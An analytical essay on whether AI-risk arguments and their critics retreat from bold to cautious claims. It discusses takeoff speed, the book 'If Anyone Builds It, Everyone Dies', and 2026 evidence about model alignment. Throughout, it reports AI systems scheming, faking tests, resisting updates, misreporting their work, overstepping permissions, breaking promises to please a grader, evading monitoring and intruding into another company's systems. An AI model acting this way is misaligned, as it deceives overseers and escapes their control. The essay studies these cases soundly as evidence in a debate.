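- A treacherous turn is likely only if no weaker system has given the game away. With gradual progress, people would presumably see less capable AIs try to deceive them and fail.

Bostrom therefore needed the premise for that argument, whether or not he called it necessary. But it doesn't follow that every argument for AI risk needs it. According to Adamczewski, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump and kept the alignment problem. In their version, misaligned AIs spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their influence over the future. This version depends on AIs being more capable than people, but no single AI has to be far ahead of the others. Other writers set alignment aside and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value.

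Garfinkel seems right about the argument in *Superintelligence*, and his critic seems right about the theory as a whole. But the critic was addressing a slightly different question, about speed, whereas Adamczewski was asking about jumps. The critic doubted that it matters much whether AI overtakes people in one week or in four years, and thought almost nobody in the field expected it to take twenty. Progress can be quick without jumping, and Pope described progress since GPT-3 as "fast, but smooth". Four years of smooth progress would leave some room for trial and error, which a jump of any kind might not.

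Dropping the jump makes it harder to argue that catastrophe is likely. In a draft summary posted in the essay's comments, a newsletter writer pointed out that it isn't clear why people wouldn't fix misaligned systems early, while they are still weak. The writer thought they might fail to because a flawed system can be useful enough to keep and hard to repair. Another commenter was confident only that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, and imagined decades of worsening accidents during which countries argued about what to do. Both accounts are plausible, but they make catastrophe depend on how people respond, which the argument from a sudden jump mostly did not. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments tended to be less detailed than the old one, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm they described would count as an existential risk.

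A commenter on the essay suggested that nobody had retreated and that the field had come to include more people with other arguments. There were surely people in 2010 whose main worry was that bad people would use AI, the commenter said, and they are now "inside the fence more than before". The record of the best-known authors fits this explanation well, since Christiano and Soares still disagree about sudden jumps. The writer who replied at length to Garfinkel also still expected highly discontinuous progress. He defended that bold claim while denying that the theory needed it, and the two positions are consistent.

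The explanation works less well for supporters who don't write papers. Someone who became worried in 2014 because of Bostrom's book and now answers doubts about a sudden jump by citing Christiano has kept their conclusion but changed their reasons for it. Adamczewski found it unclear which arguments motivated people in the field and asked them to say. Richard Ngo had raised the same issue a few months earlier in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He considered, among other possibilities, that readers had misinterpreted the original authors or that those authors had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others. He doubted that any single explanation accounted for the whole shift.

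Some supporters didn't need to believe a jump was likely. One commenter's impression was that many people who found the argument persuasive thought a jump less than 50% likely, but likely enough to prepare for. If gradual progress makes a jump look even less likely, they should worry somewhat less about that scenario, but they have no bold forecast to retract. If supporters who did expect a jump stopped expecting one, replaced a detailed argument with a less detailed one, and were still exactly as sure of catastrophe, the argument about takeoff probably wasn't what had convinced them.

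## Near-certain catastrophe and the charge that the theory cannot be refuted

Critics also find a cautious and a bold version of the theory's conclusion. The cautious version, that advanced AI could be dangerous, is easy to defend, since most people would say the same of large-scale human cloning. The bold version, that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, needs far more evidence. The most common motte-and-bailey charge against the theory is that its defenders argue for the cautious version and then act as though they had established the bold one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a good test of this charge because its title is the bold claim.

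### The claim in the title

They write, "We do not mean that as hyperbole," a line that Reason quotes in its hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Their claim applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they think a wiser, better-prepared civilisation could build a safe one.

Clara Collier reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) critically in *More Was Possible* (2025), and Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In the comments, Collier pointed out that the book's title doesn't merely warn of "an Unacceptably High Chance" of death, which she would have agreed with. Harms conceded that the authors hadn't shown that death was certain, rather than claiming that they had meant only the weaker warning. He also said they could retreat to claiming that they only meant superintelligence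 built with today's alignment techniques. He called this "a motte argument" and dismissed it as dumb, because what matters is how good the techniques will be when somebody builds superintelligence.

Harms came closer to a truism in the reply itself. While arguing that people will get only one try, Harms defined the "It" of the title as "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". Hardly anyone could deny the title on that definition, and the question becomes whether AI companies will build "it". Collier objected that an AI could be misaligned and much cleverer than people and still fail to take over, for instance because designing new organisms requires slow laboratory experiments. But Harms was arguing only that defeating a weak AI's rebellion gives nobody experience with an AI strong enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that the AI would be misaligned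 and would win, so they don't rely on Harms's definition.

The evidence that seems to support the charge most strongly comes from an exchange with Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. After MacAskill posted a short, critical review of the book, Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) attributed to him a plan that works only if researchers can solve alignment with help from weak AIs, they have enough time, and careless companies behave as well as careful ones. Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90% confident that all three conditions would hold, so the plan would have at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. He argued that nobody would load their family onto a plane with those odds.

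MacAskill answered that he didn't hold several of these views, and that the book didn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. Bensinger was reasoning from what he took to be MacAskill's premises, so out of context his argument looks like the retreat that critics describe. But he asserted the bold claim in the same post. He wrote that slower progress is better only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one.

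Bensinger also said that MIRI cares far more about whether people would favour a halt in principle and whether they see the companies as irresponsible than about whether the risk is 20–50% or worse. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, agreed that these weaker claims matter most for decisions. But he said the authors had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, which he thought they failed to justify, and that critics could reasonably respond to it. Bensinger accepted this.

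If AI had only a 10% chance of killing everyone, monitoring AI chips and preparing to pause would still make sense. A worldwide ban lasting decades would be harder to justify, because other measures might reduce the risk with fewer drawbacks. MacAskill, who has put the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, wants governments and researchers to try many such measures at once. The book's main proposal therefore depends on something close to its claim that AI will kill everyone, and its authors have not withdrawn that claim.

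Many people who recommend the book don't share its certainty. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but said he was not persuaded of its thesis. Collier reports that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz also recommend it while being much less certain of its main premise. All three have stated their disagreement in public, which weakens the suspicion that moderates are shielding extremists from criticism.

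### New reasons for the same conclusion

The conclusion has stayed the same, but some of the reasons for it have changed. Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would design AI by hand, and argued that its values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. In the book, he and Soares emphasise that companies now grow AI through a training process that nobody fully understands, and they take this as a reason to expect alien values. Collier calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because she thinks they use facts that support it and fall back on pure reasoning when the facts don't. MacAskill had hoped to see how recent developments in AI had changed their views, and was disappointed.

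Bensinger replied that the situation looks much more dire than it did in 2010. He quoted Yudkowsky on why the book gives little space to the old idea that value is fragile. The old worry was about an AI with almost the right values, such as one that cares about love and happiness but not about music and freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks present methods are too crude to get that close. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training, but whose favourite outcome in new circumstances is nothing like what its makers hoped for.

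The new premise is, if anything, bolder than the old one, so this isn't a retreat to a more cautious claim. Yudkowsky says openly what he has set aside and why, and he hasn't abandoned the old premise. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online appendix, he and Soares still warn that a superintelligence with almost every human value might produce a bad future if it lacked only a preference for novelty.

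It is less clear whether the argument depends on a fast takeoff. Collier considers one essential to the book, and complains that it gets two sentences in the introduction and is never defended. Harms and Bensinger both deny that the argument needs one. They point to the story in the book's second part, in which an AI called Sable can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity. Collier replies that Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night and can then plan its escape. A commenter corrects some of her details, noting for example that Sable's engineers had already built it to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and that the book mentions earlier models that had thought about how to avoid retraining. Another commenter accepts the corrections but notes that Sable's thinking still changes during the night in a way that defeats the company's monitoring. The story therefore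 doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but it does need safeguards to fail suddenly, before people have learned enough from smaller failures.

Harms and Bensinger say that MIRI considers current alignment research insufficient rather than irrelevant. That is the more plausible position, but MacAskill then asked how anyone can be so sure that all this work will be insufficient, even with AI assistance and extra time. Bensinger compares slower progress to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. The comparison works only if alignment is as far beyond today's researchers as making gold was beyond the alchemists, which MacAskill doubts.

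### Six behaviours, human or alien

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues make a different accusation, that Yudkowsky and Soares can fit their theory to every new observation. They say that either the two are reinterpreting their old claims or those claims were vague enough to fit anything. Barnett and colleagues think that either way, the theory explains events only afterwards. The difference matters for scoring the theory, though. Vagueness is a fault in the original claims, whereas reinterpretation is a fault in what Yudkowsky and Soares did later, which a critic can show by comparing dated texts. The essay quotes only the book and its appendix, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

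They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence. They ask for a theory that has evidence behind it and predicts something about weaker systems. The nearest thing they found was a list in the book's online appendix, on a page called *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. There Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one with strange drives that usually happen to produce helpful behaviour. Both would be helpful in ordinary use, so the authors look at unusual cases and give six:

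1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed more than any model tested before it. It faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware. Anthropic said the released version was roughly in line with other models.
2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models were willing, or at least acted as if they were willing, to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
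3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

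Barnett and colleagues reply that every one of these behaviours is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They add that the behaviours are rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept morally similar superintelligent AIs.

They seem right that the list is poor evidence for alien drives. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and models are trained on human writing that contains many examples. Collier makes a similar point about flattery, which makes money for the company by keeping users engaged. But Yudkowsky and Soares also offer the list as evidence against the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. For that purpose it doesn't matter whether the drives are alien or human, because a company that tries to build a polite assistant and gets one that behaves like a Nazi has failed to control what it made.

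Their better examples of strangeness are further down the same page. Models left to talk to each other drift into gibberish, and a Claude model playing the game *Minecraft* repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them. Barnett and colleagues don't discuss these examples, though they do discuss the page's examples of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules. S.K., in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, adds that one version of ChatGPT was obsessed with spirals and passed the obsession on to users, who then posted about it on Reddit. Ordinary human motives don't easily explain these cases, but odd behaviour doesn't show that a model has odd goals. The *Minecraft* model could have been making a clumsy attempt to do what somebody had asked.

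Other replies question whether the drives need to be alien to be dangerous. S.K. argues that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from endorsing Nazism. After a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the EA Forum in January 2026, a commenter called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith takes the worry about alien drives seriously but argues that an AI need not be humanlike to be safe. If these replies and Carlsmith are both right, finding out whether the six behaviours are human or alien wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is.

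The sixth case also bears directly on the old claim that an AI might understand human values and not care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that ChatGPT has fed people's delusions even though it will say, if asked, that doing so is harmful. They call this early evidence that an AI can know what is friendly without acting on it, but acknowledge that the model may instead lose track of this knowledge six hours into a conversation.

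### What would count against the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour very little weight. They write that a chatbot's assurance that it is friendly is weak evidence, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it said such things. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would make anyone look suspicious. They argue that, without specific evidence of a plot, it is absurd to suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody, even though the coworker might be doing so and most of the conceivable reasons for sharing cookies might not be generous.

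The analogy is only partly convincing. People trust the colleague partly because they know a lot about humans in general, and nobody has spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to get cookies. But the analogy does show that the mere possibility of a hidden motive is no evidence that one exists.

Good behaviour is only weak evidence against strange drives when a model with strange drives would probably behave well too. But if bad behaviour in a situation counts as evidence for strange drives, good behaviour in the same situation must count against them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, you think a model is equally likely to have strange drives or to be thoroughly nice. In ordinary conversation, you expect it to behave well 95% of the time if its drives are strange and 99% if it is nice. One pleasant conversation then lowers the probability of strange drives only from 50% to 49%. Under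 severe pressure, you expect bad behaviour 60% of the time from a model with strange drives and 20% from a nice one. Bad behaviour then raises the probability of strange drives from 50% to 75%, and good behaviour lowers it from 50% to 33%.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose unusual cases as the way to tell the two kinds of AI apart. In doing so they accepted a test that their theory could fail, so to that extent it can be refuted. But on the same page they warn against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence, since AIs may rewrite themselves or new methods may replace the present ones. They could use the same warning to set aside good results. A model that understood its situation might also behave well because it suspected it was being tested. A run of good results probably wouldn't change their minds much, and they don't say how far it should.

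This difficulty comes partly from the subject. Bensinger imagines a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day and so thinks the general can never stage a coup. The general's loyalty while he is weak is little evidence of what he will do when his army is large enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between helplessness and world domination. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They argue that AIs passing through this range will reveal problems that people can correct. This would work well if misaligned AIs in the middle of the range act against people and fail, but badly if they wait until they are strong enough to succeed.

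One commenter on the EA Forum repost argued that it is silly to dismiss a logical argument about future systems for lack of empirical evidence, because structural arguments are still valid tools. On this view, if a person can work out how a model might fake good behaviour in training, that is reason enough to worry about models clever enough to work it out themselves. The general point is right. An engineer in Vera's town could calculate that the dam will burst when the water reaches twenty metres, and the fact that it is holding at ten would not refute the calculation. But the engineer would have measured the strength of concrete, and Barnett and colleagues say that this kind of support is missing. The commenter was also defending only the claim that there is "enough evidence to be concerned". Using this defence to support a 90% chance of extinction would mean arguing from a cautious claim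 to a bold one.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another response on the EA Forum, agrees that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable but adds that "This does not mean they're wrong", and puts the risk at about 10%. It attributes much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. People who expect new technologies to become safe through trial and error will want proof of danger, while those who think it obviously dangerous to build an agent more powerful than all of humanity will want proof of safety.

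Barnett and colleagues go too far when they say that the theory never makes clear predictions in advance. Yudkowsky made a bet with Christiano about how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. According to Bensinger, Christiano said in 2022 that he might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30%, his 2018 figure, to 50% if he lost the bet, and he then lost. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about speed and has no bearing on whether AI will have bad goals.

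### The book, its appendix and *The Problem*

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't lay out their premises cleanly. By their count, the chapter that gives the main argument for misalignment includes about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company. But the premises can be extracted. S.K. summarised the argument chapter by chapter, and Harms reproduced another reviewer's numbered list.

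MIRI published its own numbered statement, *The Problem*, in February 2025, nine months before the essay by Barnett and colleagues. MIRI says it wrote the statement independently of the book. *The Problem* argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones. It then argues that such an AI would be lethal and that governments can still prevent this. It uses no parables, but it still states the bold conclusion and gives a number for it.

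*The Problem* also contains predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. MIRI expects AIs to appear more goal-oriented as they get better at long tasks, because finishing a long task requires working towards a result despite obstacles. It illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans constantly but never stops trying to win. MIRI also predicts that deception will become a more serious problem as models become more capable. Researchers could check both predictions against later models. A capable model that finished long projects without such persistence would count against the first. Confirming the predictions would not show that extinction is likely, but a critic who says the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems has to address them.

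*The Problem* differs from the book in more than clarity. MIRI writes there that human-level AI is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, which Harms says the book's argument doesn't need. *The Problem* also divides alignment into outer and inner problems, a division Yudkowsky had rejected in 2024 as ahistorical. It is therefore good evidence of what MIRI was arguing in 2025, but weaker evidence of how Yudkowsky himself would put the case.

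It seems fair to hold Yudkowsky and Soares to the book's conclusion and policy, since they chose to put both before the public in the strongest terms. A reviewer may also judge the book by what is in it. When defenders supplied better arguments, Collier told them to distinguish the strongest version of MIRI's case from "the text we actually have in front of us". But a critic who finds a gap in a popular book should check the appendix and *The Problem* before calling it a gap in the theory. Anyone who scores the appendix should use a dated copy.

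Collier advises readers who want the real argument to skip the book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know whether he foresaw today's chatbots, because the book, its appendix and *The Problem* all appeared after people had been using chatbots for more than two years. The three newer texts are better for testing what he and MIRI now expect from the next generation of AI.

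## Whether critics of the theory make the same move

Critics of the classic theory also have a cautious claim, that current AI models usually do what their users intend, and a bold one, that it will be easy to align AI far more capable than people. A critic would be making a motte-and-bailey argument if they used the bold claim to dismiss the danger, answered objections by saying only that chatbots behave well, and then dismissed the danger again. The same five conditions apply to this case.

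### Who says that alignment will be easy

Few named critics say so outright, but Quintin Pope comes close in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He expects that future advances won't completely break existing alignment methods, and that any problems will mostly be "ordinary engineering challenges". He supports this by listing eleven unusual ways of improving AI, such as letting networks edit their own weights. He says that most of them don't work very well, and that the advances that do work usually combine well with existing methods such as human feedback.

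Yudkowsky often compares training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat and so left them loving ice cream, a food that didn't exist when they evolved. Pope replies that people learn to like ice cream because eating it triggers their reward circuits. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, and writes, "That's all it would take". A few lines later he adds that he isn't calling this easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. Both remarks are in the same passage, so Pope wasn't retreating in response to criticism, though an opponent could quote the first as the bold claim and the second as the retreat.

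Matthew Barnett is the other obvious critic to check for this move. In 2023 he argued that GPT-4 made one part of alignment look easier, and said explicitly that making an AI care about human values was a further problem. Barnett and colleagues made bolder claims in a 2025 essay, but their remark that systems are easy to make friendly is about existing systems. Neither Pope nor Barnett answers an objection in these essays by saying that he only ever meant present models, so the charge of retreating to a weaker claim fails against both.

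A critic can still make a mistake without retreating, by treating evidence for the cautious claim as proof of the bold one. Bensinger's point about GPT-4 applies to one version of this mistake. He argued that GPT-4's skill with language makes alignment look easier only to someone who had thought much of the difficulty came from AI understanding language poorly, and he denied that MIRI had thought this.

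His point works against critics who say that MIRI should, by its own standards, change its mind. It doesn't affect Pope's argument, because Pope has his own account of how training produces values. It also doesn't fully answer the cautious claim, because a model that does what its users intend has done more than understand them. MIRI responds to that with the treacherous turn, the possibility that a misaligned AI behaves well only while it is weak.

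### How well the models of 2026 behave

Some of the best evidence for the cautious claim comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra set off roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A reviewer on LessWrong objected that counting flags on mundane tasks can't establish how aligned a model is. That is a good objection to the bold claim. The count is still relevant to the cautious claim, which is largely about mundane tasks, although a ratio doesn't show how often either model misbehaves.

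OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Weeks later, on 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the new model was better at finishing hard tasks without help but did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

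Both failures matter most when a model works alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for such work. It failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company attributes this to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. For example, if a model oversteps at one step in a thousand, and the steps are independent, it has only about a one in seven chance of finishing a 2,000-step job without overstepping. Such a model would still usually do what its user intends at any given step.

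The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 partly supports the critics. Barnett and his co-authors expect developers to find and correct problems in moderately powerful AIs, and here a developer found a problem and held the model back. But such decisions also mean that the public mostly uses models that have passed their developers' tests. The good behaviour of these models is stronger evidence about what companies release than about what training produces by default, which is the subject of the classic theory.

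### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, looks more directly at what training produces. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two look identical if the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

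They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader liked double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones, and the other copy read the reverse. The measure was:

*gap* = (share of programs with mostly double quotes when the grader likes them and users don't) − (share when users like them and the grader doesn't)

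A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers included a second party because models guess at other people's wishes. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership agreed with the law and adopted the style. The researchers used documents to convey what the grader liked because models can recognise a direct statement as a test.

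They applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other, without a grader.

The researchers then tried something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

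| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. It could keep the promise, and mostly did when it predicted that honesty would score well.

These results provide little evidence about the cautious claim. The versions of o3 came from a run aimed at capability, without safety training, so they aren't what the public used, and the tests covered only coding tasks and alignment tasks such as keeping a promise or refusing to falsify regulatory reports. The results matter more for the step to the bold claim. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that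 aims to please its grader may also score well on alignment tests. A good score would then not distinguish it from a model that shares its developers' aims.

This is awkward for Pope's advice about ice cream, because if both kinds of model act identically in training, a developer who never rewards a bad action will reward them equally. Pope could answer that a training run aimed purely at capability probably did reward some bad actions, such as cheating on tests. One result in the study fits that answer. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat showed a mean gap of 86 points on one coding habit, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version still had a gap, and the experiment can't show what caused it.

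Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow, because companies are doing more of this kind of training and models are getting better at recognising their own situation. That is plausible, but it's a forecast. The study also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case a model might try to seize control of the scoring, much as Yudkowsky imagined an AI building a robot to take over the approval button. They didn't test for that, and a broken promise in a coding exercise is much less extreme.

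### What would count against "human" failings

Barnett and his co-authors describe the misbehaviour on Yudkowsky and Soares's list as distinctly human. But people lie, cheat, flatter, blackmail and kill, so almost any harmful act by a model has a human precedent. If a precedent is enough to support the critics' explanation, no observation could count against it, which is the same fault they find in the theory.

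The explanation is testable only if it specifies where the failings come from. If it means that models pick them up from human writing, the failings should mostly be present once a model has learned to predict text, and later training on tasks shouldn't add new ones. The o3 results count against this version, since the grader's influence grew during that later training. Students also learn to please examiners, as a defender might point out. But if models learned the habit the same way, the scoring produced it, and a developer can't assume that the rest of human morality came with it.

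The explanation might instead mean that a model's motives are organised like a person's. In the summer of 2026, an internal OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had been taught. He uses the case to show that the success of rewarding good behaviour depends heavily on which situations the training covers. But a person can also be unwilling to lie and still willing to steal, so one incident proves little about whether a model's motives are like a person's. Researchers could test this by predicting a model's next failures in two ways, from what a person with its apparent motives would do and from which behaviours its training had and hadn't graded. If the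 second method kept doing better, that would count against explaining the failures by human drives.

Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume it follows human principles by default. But he also says that a model with generally decent thoughts, if trained hard enough on difficult goals, can learn to bend those thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal, which is much like a person making excuses. So both his claim about the process and Barnett's claim about the resemblance to humans could be true.

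Barnett and colleagues make the cautious claim that AIs' failings resemble ours. But their argument that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept very capable AIs depends on a bolder claim, that such AIs would be morally similar to people. The cautious claim can't support the bolder one, since an AI could share our vices and lack our affections. They make both claims openly, so this is a gap in their argument, not a retreat to a weaker claim.

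Pachocki doesn't accept the bold claim about alignment either. He calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than Sol, but believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He is well placed to know, though he is judging systems that nobody has built.

### Attacking the easiest opponent

Some critics attack a claim that hardly any of the theory's authors made. In one LessWrong discussion, a critic wrote that believers in the paperclip maximiser must think it clever enough to defeat humanity but stupid enough to misinterpret what people want. A defender called this a silly position to hold about a dangerously capable AI and asked who held it. The critic suggested that anyone who still believed in paperclip maximisers did. The defender replied that such a machine would understand human goals but not pursue them,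 and that "essentially nobody" expects a dangerously capable AI to misunderstand its designers.

The defender is right about the main texts, but "essentially nobody" probably goes too far for the wider public, since popular retellings made the example about a careless order. If some readers do believe that version, the critic was attacking a weak man rather than a straw man. The same critic then called the orthogonality thesis a motte-and-bailey. He gave the cautious claim as the mathematical fact that a universal computer can run any program, and the bold claim as "an intelligence can pick its value at random". He quoted nobody for either claim, and Bostrom's thesis is neither, so this charge fails the first condition.

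The critic's best question, which got less attention, was why developers couldn't have one AI check the next for misalignment. The defender answered that an AI too weak to be dangerous might fail to understand human values, or might not notice that its successor didn't care about them. Current models bear on the first part of that answer, because they understand ordinary moral questions well but can't take over the world. The defender conceded that alignment might turn out fine if existing AIs could keep each new one aligned as capability gradually increased.

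Pope avoids this mistake by quoting Yudkowsky and answering him passage by passage. He wrote the essay partly because he thought optimists tended not to engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. In one passage he quotes, Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI "with our basic notions of morality". Yudkowsky's example of a difficult task was getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that nobody could raise a human to care about a single strawberry and nothing else, and that it's much easier to train a model towards goals for which there are many examples.

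One commenter on Raemon's post about mottes and baileys said that the theory's defenders had also chosen weak opponents. According to the commenter, MIRI spent 2006 to 2008 refuting bad arguments from optimists and never tried to construct a good one. The commenter thought this had left MIRI far too confident that alignment is hard, and that optimists had made the same mistake to a lesser extent. Raemon's post describes careless optimists as well as careless pessimists, and illustrates the motte-and-bailey tactic with one example from the political left and one from the right.

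Another commenter there directly disagreed with Raemon's view that people will probably die unless politics changes a lot, writing, "I think that we're unlikely to die". The commenter added that if Raemon was wrong, a clearer public debate would reveal it, so the two had no reason to be political enemies.
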